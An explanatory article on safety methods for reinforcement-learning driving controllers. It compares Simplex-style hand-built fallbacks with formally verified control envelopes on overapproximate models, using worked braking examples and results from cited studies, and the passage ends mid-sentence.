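# Driving controllers trained by reinforcement learning: safety proved on overapproximate models compared with hand-built fallback and reference controllers

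## What are the two ways of making a learned driving controller safe?

A driving controller is the part of an automated car that turns information about the road into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers have traditionally written these controllers by hand, from equations of motion and fixed rules. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually a neural network, instead drives many simulated trips and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The resulting learned controller can drive well in the traffic it trained on, but the training does not guarantee that it will never cause a collision.

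Engineers have two main ways to make a learned driving controller safe. They can pair it with a simple hand-built controller that takes over near danger. Or they can use a mathematical model of the car and the traffic, prove that certain actions can never lead to a collision in that model, and restrict the learned controller to those actions.

One car following another on a straight, single-lane road is enough to explain both ways. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) study this scene in detail in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Each car has a position, a speed and an acceleration, and the cars collide when their positions are less than one car length apart. The following car (the "ego car" in the literature) picks a new acceleration at least once every *T* seconds, while the lead car may change its acceleration at any moment.

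Many production cars already perform this task as adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance function that adjusts a car's speed to that of the car ahead. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (Gadgil and Tomar, 2026) places it at Level 1 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, where the human driver stays fully engaged. The name refers to the task, which both hand-built and learned controllers can perform.

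### Learning from reward

In each round of reinforcement learning, the controller observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. In the car-following scene, the state contains the positions and speeds of both cars. The network that Prebet and colleagues trained chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating.

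The designer decides what earns reward. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) trained an adaptive cruise controller whose reward was the negative of a cost function with three equally weighted terms: the deviation from the desired gap, the size of the acceleration command, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The cost function has no separate term for a collision, so a crash counts only as a large error in the gap.

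Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why adding a penalty for crashes is not enough to make a learned controller safe. Let *p* be the probability that a trip ends in an accident, let −*r* be the reward for such a trip, and let every other trip earn between −1 and 1. Accidents then contribute −*pr* to the expected reward. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash and the penalty is 100, crashes lower the average reward by 0.01, so a reckless policy that gains 0.02 by overtaking more earns a higher average reward than a careful one.

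A larger penalty removes that incentive but makes training harder. To push the accident probability *p* down to 10⁻⁹, the penalty *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*, which is a billion. But the variance of the reward grows roughly as *pr*². With *r* at ten billion, the variance is about 10¹¹, even though the rewards for ordinary trips differ by at most 2, and the training algorithm has to work out how to improve the controller from this noisy signal. It also needs about 1/*p* trips, on average, to encounter one accident. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes this difficulty, in which the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events that matter become rarer.

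Prebet and colleagues observed the effect in the car-following scene with a network trained in highway-env, an open-source highway simulator. The simulator's other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed, and they seldom brake hard. Behind such a lead car, the network earned a mean reward of 17.63. When the lead car made an emergency stop, the reward fell to 5.44 and the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although timely braking from the starting state would have prevented the crash in every run. The test was also harsher than the training because the ego car had only the weakest braking power that the specification allows. The 99.6 per cent crash rate is therefore not an estimate for real roads, but it shows that the reward of 17.63 was a poor guide to how the network would handle a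 situation that the training traffic almost never contained.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes hard guarantees from weaker forms of safety. A penalty in the reward is a soft constraint, which makes unsafe actions less likely but doesn't guarantee safety. Other methods bound the probability of an unsafe action. A hard guarantee excludes unsafe actions altogether and requires prior knowledge of how the car and its surroundings behave.

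### Who chooses the acceleration

In the simplest arrangement, a non-learned controller drives alone, and its formula or optimisation routine sets the acceleration in every state. Engineers can read the rule and predict what it will do, which helps them argue that the controller is safe, though they still have to show this.

One way to make a learned controller safe is to add a hand-built fallback. The learned controller proposes an acceleration, and a separate check tests whether the car is too close to danger. If it is, the fallback controller acts instead. For a car that follows another, the fallback can simply brake. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller backs up a complex untrusted one. Safety depends on when the switch happens, because even a fallback that brakes perfectly is useless if it takes over a second too late.

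In the arrangement with a proved model, engineers do most of the work before the car drives. They write down what the car and the traffic could do and prove that a certain set of actions in each state, the control envelope, keeps the cars apart. The learned controller then chooses freely within the envelope. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, explain that learning remains useful after such a proof because the proof establishes only which actions are safe, and learning selects the better ones among them. For example, their model of adaptive cruise control permits a car to always increase its distance from the car ahead, which is safe but a poor way to travel.

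The two remedies overlap, because a control envelope has to be enforced and a hand-built fallback can help do this. Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to enforce an envelope. A runtime monitor can check each proposed action and hand control to a fallback when the action lies outside the envelope. A shield can remove the forbidden actions and let the network take the remaining action it ranks highest. Or a verification program can prove, before the car drives, that the network never leaves the envelope. The remedies differ in the evidence for the switch and the fallback, which is engineering judgement and tests in the hand-built remedy and a theorem about a model in the proof-based one. Fulton and Platzer distinguish their method from Simplex on this basis, since their method carries over the safety proof as well as the controller. An engineer who proves the fallback and the switching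 rule of a Simplex system safe has combined the remedies.

### Why a model may allow too much

No model reproduces a road exactly. The proof-based approach gets around this with an overapproximate model, one whose possible behaviours include every behaviour of the real system and usually more. Let *R* be the set of states that the real cars can reach, *M* the set of states reachable in the model, and *S* the set of safe states, in which the cars have not collided. The argument takes two lines:

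*R* ⊆ *M* (the model covers reality) and *M* ⊆ *S* (the proof about the model),

therefore *R* ⊆ *S* (the real cars do not collide).

A collision in *M* does not prove that *R* contains one, because it may lie in the part of *M* that the real cars never reach.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the asymmetry. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second with a clear gap of 15 metres. The ego car can brake at 4 m/s² and is assumed to react at once. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, so the ego car needs 50 metres. In the model, the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and stop after 25 metres. That would leave the ego car only 15 + 25 = 40 metres, so a crash is possible in the model. But if the actual lead car has worn brakes and cannot exceed 5 m/s², it needs at least 40 metres to stop. The ego car then has at least 55 metres available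 and stops with at least 5 metres to spare. A controller restricted to behaviour that is safe in the model would not have driven at this gap, although the gap was safe.

Such a refusal is an example of conservatism, the rejection of actions that would have been safe. Krasowski and colleagues express it as a second chain of inclusions, in which the actions a method can verify as safe are a subset of the safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. To verify an action, a method typically computes an overapproximation of the states that could follow and checks that each one is in the safe set and still has a safe action available. This check may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the model covers everything the real system can do.

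A computer can check the proof that *M* ⊆ *S*, but the proviso *R* ⊆ *M* is a claim about brakes, tyres, sensors and other drivers, and only measurement can support it. If a real lead car can brake harder than the model allows, the conclusion no longer follows, however careful the proof. Also, only statements that something never happens carry over from the model to the real car. If the ego car can reach its destination in the model, the real car may still not get there, because the successful trip may be a behaviour that exists only in the model.

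### What "formally verified" means

A property is formally verified when a computer has established it for every behaviour of a precisely stated model. The computer can check a proof step by step, as the theorem prover KeYmaera X does in the work of Fulton, Platzer, Prebet and Teuber. It can also run a sound computation, which returns a set of states that may be too large but never omits a reachable state. The proof by Prebet and colleagues for the car-following scene covers trips of any length and allows reaction times and braking strengths to vary within stated bounds.

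Testing covers only the runs carried out. If 1,000 independent runs produce no crash, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent, but only for situations drawn in the same way as the test runs. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network, this time with frequent emergency stops in its training traffic, and it completed 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car without a collision. They then searched its inputs systematically for violations of the proved conditions, and simulations started from those violations ended in thousands of crashes.

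Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) add in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that showing a self-driving car is safe by statistics alone would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and the work would have to start again after every small modification. They also say that the usual proof techniques assume that the car knows where the relevant obstacles are, at least within some error bound; that the model covers every action other road users might take; and that the equations of motion predict the effects of those actions accurately enough. If a camera misses the lead car, the first assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

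The phrase "formally verified controller" is also ambiguous, because the proof may cover the control envelope, the monitor that enforces it, or the neural network itself. A proof about the envelope does not protect a car whose learned controller runs unchecked.

### Yardstick and fallback

Non-learned controllers have two roles in this field. A reference controller drives alone and provides a performance baseline. A fallback controller takes over when the learned controller's action is not known to be safe. The two are easy to confuse because researchers call both "conventional" or "classical", and a single study may contain one of each.

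Lin and colleagues compared their learned cruise controller with a non-learned one, model predictive control, which uses a model of the car to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out only the first, and plans again at the next time step. They also computed a benchmark by optimising an entire trip at once. The learned controller's cost was 5.8 per cent above that benchmark when the test conditions resembled the training conditions and the model was exact. Its performance deteriorated outside the training range, but it did better than model predictive control when modelling errors were large. These results measure driving quality and do not show which controller is safer, because Lin and colleagues left hard constraints out of both controllers to keep the comparison fair.

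The fallback in the model of Prebet and colleagues has a much narrower purpose. When the ego car is behind, the fallback brakes with at least the guaranteed minimum force. It would be useless as a benchmark, because almost any learned controller would outperform a car that brakes at every opportunity and eventually stops on the motorway.

A hand-built controller that works well as a reference can still be a bad fallback. Pure pursuit, a popular steering method, aims the car at a point a fixed distance ahead on the desired path. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of PID and Pure Pursuit Control Algorithms* (2024), it ignores the dynamic forces on the car and assumes that the wheels do not slip. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) notes that path-tracking methods of this kind do not deal with obstacles. Pure pursuit can therefore be a fair reference for smooth lane-keeping but no help when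 the car ahead stops. Model predictive control can take obstacles into account, but Gadgil and Tomar point out that its optimisation is computationally demanding and can miss real-time deadlines, which is a drawback in a fallback.

*Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) introduced the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. The model also drives the surrounding cars in highway-env, so the same formula can both set the standard that a learned controller has to beat and drive the traffic in which that controller trains.

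## How does a hand-built fallback controller protect a learned one?

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, is designed to switch from the main controller to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a collision. Engineers first used it to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). A learned controller can fill the same role because the architecture doesn't rely on the main controller being safe.

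Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller (here the learned one), a fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control cycle, the learned controller proposes an action and the decision module predicts the resulting state. If the fallback could still keep the car safe from that state, the car carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback acts instead, from the present state, where it can still help.

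### Recoverable states

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can guarantee safety from that state. An action is recoverable if the system is still in a recoverable state one time step later.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module makes a new choice every 0.5 seconds. By the formula *v*²/2*b*, a car that brakes immediately needs 40 metres. Any other action uses up some road before the braking starts, and may also raise the speed from which the car has to brake:

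| Action for the next 0.5 s | Distance covered (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance from then on (m) | Total needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.375 | 17.5 | 30.625 | 40 |
| Hold speed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 | 21 | 44.1 | 54.35 |

If the obstacle is 52 metres away, the module allows the car to hold its speed but rejects the acceleration. At 45 metres it rejects both, though it would still accept braking at 2.5 m/s², which needs 44.84 metres in total. If the learned controller proposes holding speed at 45 metres, the fallback brakes at the full 5 m/s², because a Simplex fallback replaces the rejected action rather than computing the mildest correction.

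The module in this example simulates one cycle with the proposed action, which works when the model predicts a single next state. Phan and colleagues list two alternatives. In the first, the module computes every state the system could reach within one step and checks that all of them are recoverable. In the second, engineers shrink the recoverable region in advance by the most the state can change in one step, and the module only checks whether the present state is inside the smaller region. The second check needs little computation, but it takes control away from the learned controller earlier than necessary.

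### The safety argument

The guarantee follows by induction. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows when the car takes action *a* in state *s*, and *β*(*s*) the fallback's action in state *s*. Phan and colleagues define *R* as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and contains *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) whenever it contains *s*. Once the car is in *R*, it therefore stays there as long as the fallback drives.

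Assume that the car starts in *R* and is still in *R* at the beginning of some cycle. The decision module carries out the learned action *a* only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the second property keeps the car in *R*. Either way the next state is in *R*, so the car never enters an unsafe state. The argument does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so it holds even for a network with random weights.

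This protection depends on the fallback, the check and the model. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions for its own design. The check must accept only safe actions. Every state in the invariant set must have a safe action that leads back into the set, and the car must start in the set. The safety software must also operate only in the conditions for which engineers verified it.

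The obstacle example shows what happens when one of these fails. After half a second of full braking from exactly 40 metres away, the car is still recoverable, but it needs all of the remaining 30.625 metres to stop. If the road is wet and the brakes provide only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The decision module worked as designed, but the set *R* was too large for the wet road.

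Braking to a standstill is safe only if nothing drives into the stopped car. Bansal and colleagues assume that all obstacles are static, and note that their guarantee extends to obstacles moving away, since these only add to the available stopping distance. Crossing traffic needs a different argument and perhaps a different fallback.

Neural networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems and graphics processors, whose response times vary, and a braking command that arrives too late is as bad as a wrong one. Nesti and colleagues therefore use a hypervisor, a program that runs separate virtual machines on the same hardware, to divide one computer into two isolated parts. The network runs in one part, and the sensors, actuators, decision module and fallback run in the other. The fallback can then take over when the network misses a deadline or an attacker compromises its operating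 system. The isolation protects the fallback from the network's faults, but not from errors in the fallback's own code.

### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. That may suit the test of an experimental controller, but a car with this rule would end its trip after one of the learned controller's actions was rejected. If control instead returns as soon as the learned controller proposes an acceptable action, the two controllers may alternate every few cycles, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a system unstable.

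Designers set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for letting the fallback take over. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for parts of obstacles that its sensors might miss gives 0.41 metres, and the fallback has to take over before the nearest obstacle comes closer than that. The learned controller gets control back only when the distance is at least 0.81 metres. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 metres in five time steps at full speed, so another takeover cannot follow immediately.

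The return condition affects how much of the trip the learned controller drives and what the fallback must be able to do. It does not affect safety, because the decision module keeps checking every action. A rover that only braked would stay in front of the obstacle and might never reach the 0.81 metres. The fallback therefore stops, picks a safe heading at random, turns, and drives that way until the learned controller can resume.

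### Learning from the interventions

Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller on the mistakes that cause the fallback to intervene. While the fallback drives, the network continues to propose actions, which the rover does not carry out, and a simulation predicts the result of each one. A proposal that would have triggered a takeover receives a reward of −20,000, reaching the target receives 10,000, and every other action receives a penalty that grows with the distance to the target.

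Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting states. The fallback intervened in 456 runs and drove for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one update of the network. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting states. Before these updates, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. Afterwards, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training brought less improvement. The obstacles stood in the same places throughout, so the experiment mainly shows that a network can correct its mistakes in a familiar layout. The network still needs the fallback because it did not eliminate unrecoverable actions.

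A second experiment, with an inverted pendulum, used a fallback during the original training. In one version, the fallback's action replaced every unrecoverable proposal, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own proposal. When tested without the fallback from 1,000 starting states, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while the penalised networks never did. A fallback that corrects mistakes during training can leave the network completely dependent on it.

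Phan and colleagues preferred rewards to imitation because a network that copies the fallback may also copy its poor performance. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses imitation instead, because a suitable reward is hard to design and a badly chosen one leads to bad driving. In the simplest form of the method, the learned controller drives, the safety controller intervenes when needed, and the network learns to reproduce the actions carried out. This repeats until the interventions stop or a set number of rounds has passed.

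To preserve the network's driving skill, Zhou and colleagues also developed a version that computes safe trajectories as close as possible to what the original network would have done, then trains the network on them. Confidence in the repaired network grows with the number of sampled trips in which it triggers no interventions, but this evidence is statistical and does not replace the induction argument.

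### Pure pursuit as the fallback

Pure pursuit can serve as a fallback when the danger is leaving the path, though it doesn't help against a braking car. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) studied a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement two metres wide.

The learned controller was trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data instead of new trial and error. The data came from three conventional controllers following paths in simulation. A second training run was stopped early to produce a deliberately bad controller. The fallback was pure pursuit with a fixed lookahead distance of one metre and a top speed of 0.5 m/s, half the robot's maximum.

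To find the recoverable region, Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs. They counted a run as recovered if the robot settled within 0.1 metres of the path for at least 1.5 seconds. Some runs failed because the robot kept swinging from side to side, and the nearest of these failures limited the region. Inside the region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They shrank the region by 0.05 metres, the distance the robot can travel in one control period, and used the result as the switching boundary. The slowest recovery in this smaller region took 12.45 seconds, so the fallback had to drive for at least that long after every takeover.

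Each controller then drove 30 times around a 70-metre track with right-angled turns:

| Controller on the square track | Mean deviation (m) | Largest deviation (m) | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, fully trained, alone | 0.305 | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Learned, training cut short, alone | 1.092 | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Pure pursuit fallback, alone | 0.164 | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained, with fallback | 0.182 | 0.708 | 0.492 |
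| Training cut short, with fallback | 0.198 | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Regulated pure pursuit, alone | 0.271 | 0.734 | 0.949 |

Both learned controllers exceeded the one-metre limit when they drove alone, and neither did with the fallback. But the largest deviations with the fallback, 0.708 and 0.936 metres, were greater than the 0.681 metres the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute the 0.936-metre deviation to sharp turns that their simulations had not covered. The recoverable region was estimated from samples, and the robot stayed within the limit because the limit happened to leave enough margin for the error.

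The fully trained controller with its fallback was no faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. On a gently curving track, the combination was about 9 per cent faster than the fallback. Regulated pure pursuit, a standard variant that adjusts its speed and lookahead distance to the path, drove almost twice as fast as the protected controller on the square track and also stayed within one metre of the path. A better non-learned controller could therefore have supplied most of what the learned controller added in these tests. Jäger and colleagues give the small recoverable region and the long waiting time as reasons for the low speed.

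### Making the recoverable region larger

A fallback with a larger recoverable region would let the learned controller drive more often, as would several fallbacks with complementary regions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried the second option in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using two versions of regulated pure pursuit set to 1.0 m/s and 1.5 m/s. The learned controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state.

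A sound computation that covers all states in a cell at once replaces the earlier sampling, and it is repeated for different ranges of path curvature. While the robot drives, the decision module uses only the ranges that match the path ahead, so on a straight stretch it does not have to allow for the sharpest bend covered. Control returns to the learned controller when the robot enters a small region around the path where the computation guarantees convergence, rather than after a fixed waiting time.

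In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, a conventional controller stood in for the learned one, and the researchers reversed its steering command for three seconds in each run. When both fallbacks were available, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path when a fallback took over, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres when only one or the other was available. The robot stayed within the one-metre limit in every run.

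The physical robot did worse, breaking the limit in every configuration when the decision module predicted only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, as the theory allows. The largest deviation was 11.44 metres. The equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits. Predicting ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit with either fallback alone, but with both available it still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. These failures occurred when the system switched directly to the faster fallback, which shows that adding a fallback also adds ways to switch wrongly. There were no failures with fifteen steps, but the longer prediction is a safety margin found by experiment, so the proof does not cover it.

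On a final outdoor course, with a twelve-step prediction, a neural network drove the robot. The network had learned by imitating a human operator, not by reinforcement learning. Over three runs, it needed about one short intervention per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

In black-box Simplex, as Jäger and colleagues (2026) describe it, the decision module checks a whole sequence of commands while the system runs, instead of relying on a recoverable region computed in advance. If the check does not finish in time, the module uses a stored safe sequence. In the obstacle example, the sequence to check would be the learned controller's next action followed by braking to a standstill. If the check succeeds, the car carries out the action and stores the braking plan; if it fails, the car follows the plan stored one cycle earlier. This method accepts more actions than a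 fixed region does but needs more computation in every cycle. With precomputed regions, Jäger and colleagues measured decision times of 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond cycle.

A plan has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. The safety controller of Zhou and colleagues checks only whether some sequence of actions avoids danger for a fixed number of steps. If the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, now 35 metres from the obstacle, a check that looks two seconds ahead succeeds, because two seconds of full braking take the car 30 metres without hitting anything. But the car is still moving at 10 m/s and needs another 10 metres to stop, with only 5 left. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their controller may find no safe continuation, in which case it at least gives some warning before the accident.

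### When the fallback gets in the way

A fallback that can only stop the car stops for harmless obstacles as well as dangerous ones. Bansal and colleagues measured this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned driver called TransFuser++. A separate safety layer detected obstacles with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and ordered a full stop when the learned driver missed one. To imitate a miss, the researchers replayed commands recorded on an empty road.

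When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone crashed in all ten runs, and the safety layer prevented every crash. The learned driver alone completed all ten runs without a collision when the obstacle was in the next lane, but it completed only one with the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues then let the safety layer use the learned driver's lane detection, so that it just released the throttle for obstacles in the next lane. With this change, the car completed seven of ten runs, again without a collision.

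This breaks a rule of safety engineering, because the trusted part now relies on output from the untrusted part. Bansal and colleagues defend it by arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, and that a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. But their own calculation shows that if both functions fail together, the risk can be higher than with the stricter safety layer. They also tried telling the planner about the missed obstacle so that it could look for another route before the layer intervened. In a different simulator, with a planner that accepts such information, 29 of 39 runs reached their destination.

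Preventing collisions also doesn't ensure that a car completes its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty commands that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden zone or used up the trip's budget. With a Simplex system that checked only for physical danger, the cars completed 44 per cent of their missions, the same share as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still achievable raised this to 73 per cent. Most of these tests used a rule-based planner, so the weakness comes from what the decision module checks and has little to do with learning.

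The two controllers can block each other. Suppose a parked van fills the lane and the learned controller selects a manoeuvre to steer around it, which first brings the car closer to the van. A decision module that considers only the distance straight ahead rejects the manoeuvre, and the fallback brakes. When the learned controller regains control, it selects the same manoeuvre and the module rejects it again.

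A fallback controller and the primary controller can interfere with each other so that the vehicle makes little progress towards its goal. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes such situations but does not measure how often they occur. The team, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, had built a formally verified fallback for collision avoidance between aircraft. Because of this interference, they started a project called Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning, which looked for guarantees about the neural network itself, so that the aircraft would avoid collisions while straying as little as possible from its course.

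## Is a driving controller safe because it was not learned?

Engineers can read a hand-built controller line by line, but a short, readable rule can still cause a crash. Two kinds of proof give stronger evidence. A design proof shows that the rule, written as mathematics, keeps the cars apart in a model of the road. An implementation proof shows the same for the car's program, which can contain overflows and coding mistakes that aren't in the mathematics.

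### A cruise control design proved safe in 2011

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) gave an early design proof in *Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

In their model, every car can accelerate at up to *A* and has an emergency brake with a strength between *b* and *B*. Controllers choose a new acceleration at least once every *ε* seconds. Let *x* be position and *v* speed, with the subscript *f* for the follower and *l* for the leader. The follower is safely behind if *x*_f < *x*_l and

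*x*_f + *v*_f²/2*b* < *x*_l + *v*_l²/2*B*.

The follower can then stop behind the leader even if the leader has the strongest brakes and the follower the weakest. This condition is the invariant of the proof. The follower may always brake, but it may choose its acceleration freely only if it has more room:

*x*_f + *v*_f²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*_f) < *x*_l + *v*_l²/2*B*.

The term *Aε*²/2 + *εv*_f is the distance the follower covers if it accelerates as hard as it can until its next decision. Multiplying it by *A*/*b* gives the extra braking distance from the higher speed. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with *A* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 m/s² and *ε* = 0.5 seconds. The invariant then requires a gap of more than 15 metres, and the follower can choose its acceleration freely only if the gap is more than 29.35 metres. At any gap in between, it has to brake.

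Loos and colleagues extended the result from two cars to a lane with any number of cars, then to cars that join and leave the lane, and finally to a highway with any number of lanes. Reaction delays do not add up along a line of traffic because each car leaves enough room to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The highway proof reuses the two-car result, so engineers can substitute another cruise controller once they have proved it safe for two cars.

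The proof assumes straight lanes, accurate data about the car ahead at least every *ε* seconds, and accelerations that take effect immediately. It also assumes that every car follows the rules, including when it changes lanes. Loos and colleagues left sensor errors and curved lanes to later work. Their rule is a control envelope, so the proof covers any controller that stays within it, whether hand-written or learned.

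In *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, Vakili, Singh and colleagues refined an abstract safety concept into a design with several driving modes and verified it with KeYmaera. This brought the concept closer to a usable controller, but the proof is about the design, and the step to working code remains.

### A plausible rule that was wrong

A rule for stopping in time can look correct and still fail. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied a safety controller that makes the same kind of check as the Simplex decision module in the obstacle example. It accepts an acceleration *a* for the next *T* seconds if the obstacle is at least this far away, where *b* is full braking:

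*vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

Suppose a car moves at 2 m/s and the main controller requests braking at 4 m/s² for one second. Full braking is 8 m/s². The car stops after half a second and covers 0.5 metres. But the formula treats the car as reversing for the other half second, so it gives a required distance of only 0.25 metres. If the obstacle is 0.3 metres away, the safety controller accepts the request and the car hits the obstacle, even though full braking would have stopped it in time.

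Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the rule by adding a separate case for a car that stops within the cycle. They also showed that the faulty rule can be proved safe if the model represents the car only at the end of each full cycle, because the model then leaves out the moment when the rule causes a collision.

### Checking an endless drive in one step

Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, checked programs instead of designs. Their cruise control specification requires the ego car to stay 5 to 200 metres behind the lead car, with a time gap (that distance divided by the ego car's speed) of at least 0.8 seconds. Both cars travel at 1 to 130 km/h. The ego car can brake at up to 4 m/s² and the lead car at up to 2 m/s².

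A drive has no fixed length, so a program cannot simulate every possible drive to its end. Nenchev and colleagues therefore computed a *control invariant set*. From every state in this set, whatever the lead car does within its limits, at least one allowed acceleration keeps the next state in the set. The recoverable region of a Simplex fallback has the same property, but a control invariant set depends only on what the car can do, not on what a particular fallback can do.

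The set guarantees that a safe acceleration exists, but a controller may not choose it. The check therefore tests, for every state in the set and every allowed acceleration of the lead car, whether the controller's choice leads back into the set 0.2 seconds later. If it always does, a car that starts in the set never leaves it.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, 16 metres apart, which is exactly the minimum time gap of 0.8 seconds. If the lead car brakes at 2 m/s² and the controller holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 15.96 metres within one step. The time gap is then 0.798 seconds, so the controller fails.

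To run this check on real code, Nenchev and colleagues used a bounded model checker, a tool that treats a program's inputs as unknowns and searches for values that violate a stated condition. The same search also finds integer overflows and out-of-bounds array reads. The tool is called "bounded" because it follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, here 1,000. It would miss an error after that point, so the researchers made sure that all loops in the controllers ended earlier. If the tool finds a violation, it returns the traffic situation that caused it.

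### Splitting the check for a neural network

The neural cruise controller was trained on recorded driving and by reinforcement learning, with a reward for safety, efficiency and comfort. It has only one hidden layer of 30 neurons, but the bounded model checker reached its one-hour limit without a result. Each neuron either passes on a positive value or outputs zero, so 30 neurons allow up to about a billion combinations.

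Nenchev and colleagues therefore divided the work into three steps:

1. The model checker runs the real network with its surrounding code, but only for a few chosen states.
2. A tiny network with three hidden neurons and random parameters replaces the real one, and the model checker examines the code that loads and runs it. This step doesn't test whether the network drives safely.
3. Marabou, a tool built to verify neural networks, searches the whole safe set for a state in which the real network chooses an acceleration that leads out of the set.

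The controller passes only if all three steps succeed. Marabou found a violation in about a minute. Checking the code around the network took most of the 21.4 minutes in total.

### The short controllers failed

Nenchev and colleagues tested four cruise controllers and three lane-keeping controllers:

| Controller | Task | Lines of code | Result | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Cruise | 10 | Failed | 3.0 |
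| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise | 15 | Failed | 5.1 |
| Model predictive | Cruise | 5,521 | Passed | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Cruise | 1,672 | Failed | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane | 8 | Failed | 2.5 |
| Stanley | Lane | 12 | Failed | 4.9 |
| Model predictive | Lane | 1,521 | Passed | 7.8 |

The times do not include computing the safe sets, which took up to six minutes each and were used for all controllers on the same task.

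The most readable programs failed. The predictive cruise controller passed, although it is the longest program and few engineers could judge its safety by reading it. It is long because the researchers solved its optimisation problem in advance and exported the solution as 348 simple control rules, each for its own region of states.

In every failure of a cruise controller, the lead car was braking hard, the time gap was short and the ego car braked too little. The proportional controller, which sets the acceleration in proportion to a speed error, braked only slightly, while the Intelligent Driver Model and the neural network braked almost fully. The Stanley controller, which steers according to the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading, passed after the researchers raised one tuning parameter from 2 to 4, so its safety depended on a number whose importance is not obvious from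 the code.

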